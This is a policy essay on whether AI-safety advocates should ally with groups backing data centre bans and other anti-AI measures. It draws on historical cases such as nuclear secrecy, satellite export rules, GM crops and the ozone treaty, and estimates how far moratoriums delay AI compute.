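| **Votes if the clause stays** | **49** | **55** |
| **Votes if the sponsor cuts it** | **54** | **54** |

In the first case, the bill fails by two votes. Cutting the testing clause loses three supporters and gains eight, so the bill passes. The sponsor may think testing is a good idea and still cut the clause, and the 46 members who backed the bill for child safety lose nothing they wanted.

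In the second case, nine members insist on the clause instead of three, and the extra six come from the bill's opponents. The bill now passes with the clause, and a vote to cut it would fail. The nine stand for legislators with their own reasons to demand testing, perhaps because voters would punish them for dropping it or because an accident has frightened them. Leicht saw no obvious way for public concern about frontier safety to grow that strong. In his 2026 interview he still doubted that it would become a major issue with voters, but said that AI's hacking abilities had alarmed senior American officials. That alarm could supply some of the missing votes without a mass movement.

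Loyal allies would help less than one might hope. In the first case, suppose that ten of the 46 refuse to vote for the bill if the sponsor cuts the clause. The shortened bill then fails with 44 votes, and the full bill still fails with 49. Unless the threat persuades two of the eight to vote for the full bill, the child safety groups lose their bill over another group's clause.

Leicht instead proposes a trade with the people who want AI to advance quickly. Congress would pass narrow but strong federal rules on frontier safety, with at least fairly light testing before release or some regulation of the developers themselves. In exchange, federal law would override some state AI laws, including some on subjects other than frontier safety. He wanted both sides to negotiate soon because he expected they would both lose influence as AI became a bigger political issue.

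This deal would override some state laws that the advocates' present allies want. Leicht suggests that safety groups with close ties to those allies could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they will not fight the deal. They would be sacrificing their partners' aims for their own, which is what he predicts the partners will do to them. He admits that this would hurt them within the coalition, but says that unity alone does not get laws passed. The allies might remember it for longer than he allows, and a deal that its supporters deny supporting would have little legitimacy.

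Leicht returned to the problem in March 2026, after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their construction ban. In *Press Play To Continue*, he predicts that a broad anti-AI coalition would keep the ban and give up harder measures, such as limits on exports or on development inside companies. An international treaty would take much longer than a domestic ban, and politicians facing an election would want to claim their victory. Coalition members who think a purely American pause is harmful would then have helped bring one about. The bill as introduced does restrict chip exports, so his prediction is about what would survive the bargaining.

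### The case for joining

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Georgetown University researchers Arnold and Toner (2024) discuss a split between people who fear catastrophe from AI and people who work on present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They argue that the feud was leaving industry lobbyists with less opposition. The two camps did not have to agree on which danger was greater, because several policies would serve both.

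Both camps need regulators who understand AI, reliable ways to measure what models can do, and auditors who are independent of the companies they audit. Arnold and Toner suggest that federal agencies could require outside certification for some of the AI systems they buy, and that a public body could oversee the auditors, as one already does in American accounting. They also propose a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate, as well as disclosure rules and clear liability for harm.

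This is a good answer to the problem in the invented vote, where the testing clause was easy to cut because child safety groups had no use for it. An office that investigated both chatbots that harm children and models that escape their developers' control would be harder to remove, because the child safety groups would also want to keep it. Leicht replies that the easy overlap is running out, because some states already require basic transparency and the federal government already has a centre that tests AI. None of Arnold and Toner's policies slows AI by itself, so they help advocates who want better rules more than those who mainly want more time.

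A group that joins early may also get to write the text. A county commissioner could add a clause on untested models to a data centre ban while she is drafting it, but hardly after the vote. The Sanders bill leaves more room for influence because it doesn't define its test for lifting the ban. Somebody will have to define that test if the bill advances, and safety advocates who stayed away would have little say. But neighbours would get their ban on the first day, while safety advocates would have to wait for Congress to pass the rules that end it, and by then the neighbours might have stopped campaigning.

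Supporters of big-tent protest, which welcomes people with any grievance about AI, think Leicht is wrong about the choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, who organises the left wing of the coalition at Humans First. He says Congress will deal with AI regardless, and whichever organised groups turn up will shape the result. He thinks safety advocates can match the industry's money and influence only by allying with groups that have power of their own. If he is right, the danger that allies will cut a safety clause from a bill is a poor reason to avoid an alliance, because without the alliance the clause would never have been in the bill.

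McCoy also thinks the different worries are more closely related than they look. He calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centres the "symptoms" of one problem, a small set of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, calls the other issues "side roads" to the same destination. This could be a good way to start a conversation with a worried parent, but it does not show that a law about children would reduce the risk of extinction. Sherman's own record also illustrates Leicht's fear of association. The Center for AI Safety parted with him soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI labs a proper reaction. He said he regretted the language.

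Coalitions usually bring together people with different starting points, and working together can build trust between them. The British campaign against the slave trade joined former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and religious leaders. It took 20 years to win its first major law, longer than many safety advocates think they have. The evidence from AI is mixed. The actors' union endorsed a safety bill after winning its own protections. But the newsletter Understanding AI describes a 2026 congressional primary in North Carolina in which Sanders backed the challenger, Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labour and AI, told the newsletter that Sanders's talk of existential risk alienated some people on the labour left.

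Felix De Simone, organising director of the protest group PauseAI US, told Transformer that people may join for any reason as long as they accept the group's proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks a similar agreement on one overall goal has held the climate movement together. She suggested that groups worried about AI could meet regularly to find a shared goal, but she was not sure they ever would.

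### When allies mean different things by one word

Members of PauseAI US want the same thing for different reasons. In other alliances, people use the same word for different things without noticing. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called these "conflationary alliances" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over ten years, he had asked about 30 people what they meant by consciousness, and their answers ranged from introspection to the feeling of being awake. More than four-fifths of those he told about the other answers seemed surprised. He reported these informal conversations from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but they illustrate the idea. A large group can agree that consciousness matters because nobody has defined it. A precise definition would split the group, so its members tend to resist one,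 deliberately or by habit.

Critch lists "safety" among the AI terms that people may use this way. "Existential risk" could be another. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls the concentration of power and wealth in technology companies society's greatest existential risk. A safety advocate who agreed might discover much later that the writer meant corporate power rather than human extinction. Critics even disagree about whether AI works. Masley notes that some think it is dangerous because it is very capable, and others because it is very stupid.

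"Pause" has at least three meanings. Neighbours want developers to stop building data centres, workers want employers to stop replacing them with AI, and safety advocates want companies to stop developing more capable models. Leicht said in his interview that if unemployment reached 10 per cent, a government could stop companies from using AI agents in workplaces but let development continue inside the labs. Workers might then get the pause they asked for while the danger safety advocates fear kept growing.

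Vague demands attract people. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the march in San Francisco in March 2026, asked each AI company to pause if all the others did, without explaining how this would work. The march drew about eight times as many people as earlier American AI safety protests. He could leave the details open because he was organising a march, but a bill has to specify who must stop doing what, and allies who have never discussed this will find out then that they disagree.

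Critch does not think big-tent politics has to work like this. In *Conflationary Alliances* he says he tries to rely on a shared word only when he is willing to openly acknowledge that people mean different things by it. An advocate at a data centre hearing could do the same by saying she supports the moratorium because of what companies will train there, and that most people in the room have other reasons. She might lose some applause, but nobody could later accuse her of hiding her aim.

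### What each side expects to see

Leicht and supporters of a big tent disagree about what will happen as a bill nears passage. Leicht expects sponsors to remove the clause on frontier models when they need the last few votes, and other groups to accept the change. If a union or child safety group publicly refused to support the bill without that clause, that would be strong evidence against his prediction, especially if the group put its own demands at risk by refusing. The clause's survival would be much weaker evidence if the industry had never objected to it.

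What the clause requires should also affect whether allies defend it. By Arnold and Toner's reasoning, allies will defend auditors, incident investigators and liability rules that they can use themselves. They have much less reason to defend limits on training inside companies, which do little for allies such as parents or truck drivers.

If Leicht is right about movements, a group that changes its main demand to suit new technology will lose members or split, and its speakers will increasingly talk about jobs and corporate power. PauseAI US's approach would look better if members who joined over jobs or data centres still turned up to demand a halt to frontier development when no local project was at stake.

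Local victories also test whether the alliance lasts. McCoy's hopes depend on some neighbours staying in it after a developer withdraws its plan or offers to pay their electricity bills. They would then be campaigning for rules on models that companies will train somewhere else.

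## What happened when other technologies were restricted for mixed motives

Most restrictions on AI are too recent to show whether the coalitions behind them will last, how rivals will adapt or which laws will follow. Governments also restricted nuclear knowledge, satellites, genetically modified crops and ozone-destroying chemicals partly for safety or security and partly for political or commercial reasons. Historians and economists have had decades to study the results of those restrictions.

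### Nuclear secrecy and Britain's bomb

Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War and agreed in 1943 that neither would use it against an enemy without the other's consent. The United States ended this partnership with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that the Act covered civilian as well as military information and that anyone who passed it on could face the death penalty.

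The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes an earlier bill, backed by the Army, that Congress rejected because it gave the military too much power. Scientists had pressed this objection, and the replacement bill at first reflected their views, even allowing some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Then, in February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Brown notes that a section called "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information". The final law put atomic energy under civilian control, as the scientists had wanted, but it was far more secretive than many of them wanted. Leicht predicts that safety clauses in other groups' bills will be changed in a similar way, though to win the last few votes rather than in response to a spy scandal.

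Britain responded by building its own bomb. A few ministers decided this secretly in January 1947, without the main economic ministers, who might have objected to the cost. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said Britain could not accept an American monopoly and that "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested a bomb in October 1952 and decided in 1954 to develop a hydrogen bomb too, partly hoping to restrain the United States.

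The Act probably delayed Britain, which had to develop its bomb with little American help. It did not slow the United States, which tested a thermonuclear device a month after Britain's first atomic test. It also came too late to stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had already passed secrets from the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949.

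The Act was at most part of the reason Britain built a bomb. Britain had decided to acquire one in 1941, before the United States did, and began planning to produce plutonium in 1945. Brown attributes the later programme to fear of the Soviet Union and a wish to remain a great power, as well as distrust of the United States. The Act added to that distrust, so it gave Britain more reason to compete even as it held Britain back, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

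The Act's effect on regulation was mixed. At home, it created a civilian commission that had to keep Congress informed, which gave elected politicians their first chance to scrutinise atomic policy. Abroad, American diplomats proposed an international agency to control uranium mining and other dangerous activities, but the Soviet Union resisted and the plan failed. Britain also gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, in a deal that brought it some technical information and gave the Americans more uranium.

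Full cooperation returned only in 1958, twelve years after the Act. The Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellites the previous autumn, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the moment to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts. Shared fear of the Soviet Union brought them back together, and the agreement they signed was about building weapons rather than limiting them.

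### Satellites on the munitions list

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while launching a satellite made by Loral, an American company. The insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches, so engineers from Loral, its competitor Hughes and other companies reviewed the failure. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for Congress, describes the alarm over allegations that the companies had given China advice that could improve both its space rockets and its long-range missiles, which share many parts. Loral denied passing on any significant technology.

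Party politics also played a part. In 1998 President Clinton let Loral export another satellite to China while prosecutors were investigating the company. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and press reports alleged that politics had influenced Clinton's decision. Later that year Congress passed a law that moved all commercial satellites to the munitions list, which put them under the same export rules as weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The law, which took effect in March 1999, also removed the president's power to take satellites off the list.

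American manufacturers then appeared to lose a lot of business. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites an earlier finding that their share of global satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. Companies blamed the rules for the loss of about $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The Space Review reports a fall from 83 to 50 per cent and says the export rules played a significant part but do not explain all of it.

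Foreign companies also began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no American parts and so needed no American permission. The French company Alcatel Space was the first, in 2002. When the Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed the American space industry in 2012, one company complained that European customers asked local suppliers to copy its designs, and that the copies then competed with its products in the United States. Another called itself "the supplier of last choice". China's efforts to replace American chips are a similar, more recent response.

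In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) argues that this familiar story exaggerates the harm. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The fall in the early 2000s coincided with the end of the dot-com boom, when several American satellite companies went bankrupt. The comparison with 1996–98 is also misleading. Analysts record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The 63 per cent figure therefore includes many satellites that customers ordered in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules also applied.

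The ITAR-free satellites were less successful than the advertising suggested. The first one to bring in revenue was launched in 2005 on a Chinese rocket. American investigators later found that the best-selling model contained American parts, whose suppliers had failed to get export licences. By 2013 its manufacturer had abandoned the line. Hoffner accepts that the licensing rules cost American companies money, but doubts that the rules created those companies' foreign competitors. Europe and China had military and economic reasons to build satellites anyway.

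It is harder to tell whether the rules slowed China. Kan reports that China launched no commercial satellites between 2000 and the autumn of 2003, so its launch business did suffer. But its rockets had already become reliable. After a run of failures, China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. If American advice helped make them reliable, China had received it before Congress acted.

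The law was also poorly targeted. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), when an American satellite was launched from Russia, the manufacturer had to pay for guards to protect the special table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite had left it. Yet the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers who were discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

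The two departments concluded that keeping widely available satellites on the munitions list hurt American manufacturers and brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Officials could move other products to lighter rules when foreign companies began selling them, but for satellites they needed an act of Congress. Congress passed one in early 2013, and according to the Office of Space Commerce, commercial communications satellites came off the list on 10 November 2014, more than 15 years after they were added.

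The new rules were much closer to targeted regulation. They kept the strictest controls for military satellites and for other satellites that exceeded stated performance levels. Congress still insisted on banning sales to China, and Hoffner thinks this concession made the reform possible. So a narrower restriction eventually replaced the broad one, but the part that came from rivalry with China remained.

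### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops. It never formally adopted this policy and later denied the policy had existed. According to InforMEA's summary, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that five member states, the European Commission or both had held up approvals through action or inaction.

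Many Europeans feared that genetically modified (GM) crops would harm their health or the environment. Some European businesses also had reasons to welcome a halt. *What's behind GM food trade disputes?* (Jackson and Anderson, 2005) used a model of the world economy to estimate who gained, comparing two situations in which the United States, Canada and Argentina grew GM maize, soybeans and similar crops.

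| | No European restrictions | European import ban |
|---|---|---|
| Real income of EU farm households | −0.03% | +0.74% |
| Annual gain or loss for the EU as a whole | +$267 million | −$3.1 billion |

European farmers gained from the ban because it kept out competitors and raised prices at home. The model also suggests that they would have gained nothing from growing GM crops themselves, because lower prices would have cancelled out the higher yields. The estimate of Europe's overall loss excludes any value consumers placed on knowing that they were not eating GM food.

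Pesticide makers had a similar interest. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, point out that some GM crops replace chemical pesticides, and that most sellers of these crops were American while many of the affected pesticide makers were European. Around 2000, farmers' spending on agricultural chemicals fell by about 10 per cent as they spent more on GM seeds. *Trade, standards, and the political economy of genetically modified food* shows with a lobbying model that differences in how much farmers could gain from the crops may be enough to explain why European and American policies diverged.

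This evidence shows who benefited but not why officials acted, since a government that cared only about worried consumers could have chosen the same policy. Zilberman and colleagues also give weight to Europe's strong environmental groups and public distrust of regulators. The farmers and the environmental groups did not need to agree on a reason for the policy, and each made it harder for a government to give in to opponents of the policy.

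The halt is a rare example of a large market slowing a technology well beyond its borders. The American share of the EU's maize imports fell from 64 per cent in 1995–97 to 2 per cent in 1999–2001, and Canada lost all of its rapeseed sales to the EU. Jackson and Anderson report that China was reluctant to approve GM food crops after losing European sales of soy sauce, and that Zambia and Zimbabwe gave fear of losing sales to Europe as a reason to refuse American food aid. GM crops kept spreading in the Americas, but farmers there grew them mostly for animal feed and fibre.

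The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the WTO in 2003. Three years later, a WTO panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium on approving biotech products between June 1999 and August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US Trade Representative's office. The panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", as had the handling of 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. It also ruled against several countries' bans because no proper risk assessment supported them.

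The complainants had also accused Europe of breaking rules against disguised trade barriers. The panel rejected those claims, but this did not clear Europe of protectionism. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains that the panel treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure rather than as a safety measure in its own right. The panel therefore avoided the question of whether the moratorium had a scientific basis, and it did not rule on whether GM crops are safe.

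The EU never announced its halt on approving genetically modified crops, so it never stated conditions for ending it. Approvals resumed in 2004, but strict labelling rules and slow decisions had much the same effect as the halt. In later votes, each member state tended to vote the same way regardless of the crop. The United States asked the WTO for permission to retaliate in 2008, then agreed to suspend the proceedings. The US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

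Europe eased its rules substantially only in June 2026, and only for newer techniques such as gene editing. Plants equivalent to conventionally bred ones will follow a simpler procedure, while the rest stay under the existing GM rules (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026), so the first relief will come about 30 years after the halt began.

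A restriction supported for mixed motives lasted for decades and survived a defeat at the WTO, which a safety advocate could find encouraging. But it lasted even though reviews of the evidence kept finding little danger. Jackson and Anderson cite a 2003 British government review that found no harm to health anywhere in the world from the GM crops then on sale. If evidence that a technology is safe doesn't change a restriction, evidence about which uses are dangerous may not change it either.

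### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging of the four cases. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont, the world's largest producer, opposed further limits for years and cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely.

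In 1986 DuPont and the American industry's lobbying group accepted the idea of international limits on CFCs. A popular explanation is that DuPont expected to profit. CFCs were cheap, and many companies could make them, whereas substitutes would be more expensive and would favour a company with a large research budget. If governments banned CFCs, customers would have to buy the substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that commercial strategy explains much of DuPont's support for regulation. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some European officials thought at the time that American companies had substitutes ready and were using the ozone scare to sell them.

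The timing doesn't fit a simple plan to profit from a ban. In early March 1988, six months after countries signed the treaty, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. If DuPont had been hoping for a ban, it would have had little reason to argue against cuts a few weeks earlier.

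DuPont was probably easier to persuade because of its commercial interests. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could sell substitutes to the same customers. It also faced possible stricter American rules that would not bind its European competitors, so an international treaty suited it better. Once DuPont dropped its opposition, American negotiators could push for a strong agreement without fighting their own industry.

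Diplomats and scientists were more responsible for the treaty's best features. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which gave them a reason to join. It gave developing countries more time, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help them. Most importantly, it required members to review the limits regularly as new evidence emerged. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to stop producing almost all of them by 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

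Countries regulated the substitutes less strictly. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer, though much less, and the original treaty did not limit them. HFCs do not damage ozone but do warm the climate, and countries did not agree to reduce them until 2016. This fits Yandle's point that the commercial partner cares most about the details, since the rules were strictest on the product that manufacturers were ready to give up.

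DuPont could replace a dangerous chemical with a safer one that did the same job, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A company that stopped developing frontier models would be giving up its main business. A closer parallel would be a safety technique that only one developer had mastered. That developer might support a law requiring everyone to use it.

### Comparing the cases

| | Motives besides safety or security | Did the technology slow? | Response abroad | Later regulation |
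|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear sharing,** 1946–58 | Keeping a monopoly | Probably in Britain, but not in the US | Britain built its own bomb | Civilian oversight at home, but no international control |
| **Satellites,** 1999–2014 | Party politics | No clear sign | Some companies avoided American parts | Narrower rules, with the China ban kept |
| **GM crops,** late 1990s onwards | Protecting farmers and pesticide makers (disputed) | Yes, in Europe and beyond | WTO complaint, and caution among food exporters | Strict rules, partly eased in 2026 |
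| **CFCs,** 1987 onwards | Selling substitutes | Yes, production almost ended | Every UN member joined | Repeatedly tightened |

The restrictions on GM crops and CFCs slowed those technologies because they limited what people could sell in very large markets. The American rules on nuclear knowledge and satellites were meant to keep both from particular countries, which then had a reason to develop their own or buy elsewhere. The cases also differ in how easily governments could correct a mistake. The ozone treaty had regular reviews, while Congress had taken away the president's power to correct the satellite rules.

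Four cases are far too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. Historians and economists know about them because their results were dramatic, and anyone choosing them now knows how they ended. Restrictions that worked or lapsed without much notice are less likely to have been written about. We also can't observe what would have happened without the restrictions, so people still argue about how they affected Britain's bomb and the American share of the satellite market.

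None of these technologies changed as fast as AI. Congress took 15 years to correct the satellite rules, and a mistake about AI could do its damage much sooner. But foreign competitors were also slow. Britain took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one, and the first ITAR-free satellite reached orbit six years after the American rules changed. If the most dangerous period for AI lasts only a few years, some of the responses that made these restrictions backfire might come too late to matter. This is less reassuring where a foreign competitor is already close behind.

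### Allies who want a stricter rule

In *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied a larger group of cases to learn why the United States tries to impose only some of its environmental rules on other countries. She found that it usually tries when environmentalists and an American industry both want it to. The environmentalists want to protect a species or the air everywhere, and the industry wants its foreign competitors to bear the cost of a rule it already has to follow at home.

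American rules required shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape. Boat owners disliked the rule, but once they had to follow it, they had a reason to support a 1989 law that banned shrimp imports from countries without similar protection. Tuna boats had a similar reason to support limits on imports from foreign fleets that killed more dolphins. DeSombre also found that threats to restrict imports work best when the United States buys a large share of the other country's exports and seems likely to follow through.

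This is a more hopeful version of the alliance that Yandle described, because the industry's self-interest helps spread a rule that environmentalists already wanted. It also suggests a sequence in which domestic rules come first. If American developers had to test their frontier models, they would have a reason to demand that foreign developers do the same before selling in the United States. But they might instead lobby to repeal the testing rule. DeSombre's research is less informative about that risk, because it starts with rules that already existed.

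Commercial allies can still make a rule less legitimate. Several Asian countries challenged the shrimp law at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that protecting turtles was a proper aim but ruled that the United States had applied the law unfairly. It had given countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the Asian countries only four months. The United States then treated foreign countries more equally, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised application of the law, despite its protectionist supporters.

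Research on climate policy describes another way industry can help. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) argues that governments often find it easier to start by supporting clean industries than by pricing carbon. A carbon price imposes obvious costs on powerful companies, while subsidies and guaranteed markets for renewable energy create companies, workers and investors who gain from climate policy and will defend it. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) adds that early support makes clean technology cheaper, which reduces the cost of stricter rules later.

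California's experience fits this argument. In 2002 it required electricity companies to buy more renewable power, and in 2006 it passed a broad law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In 2010 oil companies funded a ballot measure to suspend the climate law until unemployment fell. Clean technology investors helped fund the campaign against the measure, and voters rejected it. One success does not prove that the earlier policy made the difference, since California already had many voters who cared about the environment. Experiments have also tested whether a weak first policy instead crowds out a stronger one.

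Meckling and colleagues' argument gives only limited support to mixed-motive restrictions on AI. The early climate policies worked by creating businesses that would earn more if the rules became stricter. A moratorium on data centres satisfies local residents, but it creates no business that would profit from testing frontier models. A law requiring outside audits would create such businesses, because auditors would gain from every extension of the requirement. A public programme that paid companies to develop better security or ways to monitor AI systems would also create businesses that could gain from stricter rules.

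Businesses that grow because of AI safety rules would also have interests of their own. American and European solar manufacturers grew with the help of climate policies, and some later asked for tariffs on cheaper Chinese panels. The tariffs they won in 2012 and 2013 protected their sales but made solar power more expensive. AI auditors could similarly defend a test that no longer found anything dangerous, as long as the law still required companies to pay for it.

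## Data centre bans: how much they slow AI and how safety advocates responded

Brown reports in *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers* that Americans have proposed more than 100 data centre moratoriums at the town, county, state and national levels. Most would pause permits or construction while officials write rules, and a few would ban construction permanently. These bans are so recent that researchers can only estimate their effect on AI so far.

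### What states and voters have restricted

Maine would have been the first state with a moratorium, but its governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill because it lacked an exemption. The state's House had voted 115 to 29 against exempting particular projects, according to TechBullion. The House passed the bill on 6 April 2026, and NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) predicted that Mills would sign it. The bill would also have set up a council to review proposals.

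New York acted first instead. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause on permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more. Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* explains that officials will use the time to work out how to measure the sites' effects on electricity, water and their surroundings. Forkast quotes Hochul's summary: "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill".

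Texas matters far more because developers plan to build so much there. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centres until the state had finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, blamed him for the speed of construction and beat him on 3 November, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). She has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

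Hinojosa's reasons have little to do with dangerous AI. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) quotes her complaint that data centres were "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity", and lists demands for union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements. She supported tax breaks for data centres in 2023, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

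The Texas legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the freeze will last about eight months if it ends with the session, and nearly a year if developers have to wait for new rules. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) reported the estimate in *得州数据中心审批冻结一延再延* (2026). Hinojosa would exempt sites already under construction.

On the day Hinojosa won, voters elsewhere decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's description of all 41 as proposed restrictions. However, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 13 of them would have favoured data centres if they had passed, and that nine of the 41 were non-binding. By its breakdown, voters passed five full bans,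 twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. They also refused to rezone or open up land for data centres in five cases. Voters took the restrictive side on 40 of the 41 measures, but only 20 of the results ban or pause construction.

Local bans can also be reversed. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a moratorium, replaced it with a checklist for developers after a lawsuit.

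### Blocked, delayed or moved

Reports on the backlash often total the projects that opponents have held back. Live in the Future's *America's Compute NIMBYs Have Frozen 38 GW of Data Center Capacity* cites the investment research firm Bernstein, which classes 38 gigawatts of planned capacity as "stranded" by local opposition, zoning fights and regulation. Another often-repeated total, $156 billion for 2025, combines blocked and delayed projects.

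These totals are a poor measure of how much compute AI companies have lost. In May 2026 the town board of Lysander, New York, passed a six-month moratorium when a developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt site there, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. If the developer gives up, the capacity is never built. If it waits, the capacity arrives at least six months late, and if it builds in another town, the capacity may arrive almost on time. A total for blocked projects could include 300 megawatts in all three cases.

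Dollar totals are even less reliable. Bernstein's 38 gigawatts are valued at $380 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Stanciuc describes Meta's planned site in Piqua, Ohio, as a $1 billion project of up to 1.4 gigawatts. These figures are so far apart that they probably don't cover the same costs.

Live in the Future also says the stranded capacity is 2.5 times the entire American data centre fleet, which it estimates at 15 gigawatts. In October, however, Goldman Sachs expected the United States to have 64 gigawatts by the end of 2026, according to 财联社's *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026). Bernstein's 38 gigawatts of stranded capacity would be about three-fifths of that.

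Forecasts of how much capacity developers will finish are a better guide to the effect on AI. Goldman cut its forecast for the end of 2027 by only 5 gigawatts, to 90, and concluded that the opposition had barely changed growth up to then. The reason, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), is that developers in the 20 leading states had already started building about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues were less sure about 2028, when they expected 62 gigawatts of additions, mostly on sites where work had not begun. They called a long freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to American construction. After the elections, Goldman still thought 52 gigawatts could come online in 2028, according to Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026).

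If developers build less than that, the bans may not be the cause. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, point out that AI shares were falling before the election because investors doubted the industry's revenue. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it.

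### From gigawatts to hours

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if developers built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. Masley reports this figure without the calculation behind it. A few round-number assumptions give the same result, though Narayanan may have reasoned differently.

Suppose the state would have had a fiftieth of the country's new capacity. Goldman's forecasts imply that the United States will add 26 gigawatts in 2027, so the ban would remove about 0.5 gigawatts, or 0.58 per cent of the 90 gigawatts expected by the end of the year. Computing power grows faster than the buildings do, because chips improve. If it grows 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes, the time it needs to make up 0.58 per cent is

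ln(1 / (1 − 0.0058)) ÷ ln(2.8) ≈ 0.0056 years, or about 49 hours.

If developers protected their research by mostly cutting the computing power used for the services they sell, computing power for research might fall by only a tenth to a fifth as much. The delay would then be 5 to 10 hours.

The same method gives larger numbers for larger bans.

| One-year ban | Missing capacity | Share of American capacity | Delay in computing power | Delay in research if developers protect it |
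|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average state, 2027 | 0.5 GW | 0.6% | 2 days | 5–10 hours |
| Texas, 2028 | 16 GW | 11% | 6 weeks | 4–8 days |
| Whole country, 2027 | 26 GW | 29% | 4 months | Too large a loss to protect research from |

The Texas row uses Goldman's figure of 52 gigawatts for 2028 and SemiAnalysis's estimate that nearly 30 per cent of that year's additions will be in Texas. It assumes that none of those projects will be finished that year, which overstates the delay because some will have started before the freeze. Even so, a ban in Texas could matter about 20 times as much as one in an average state.

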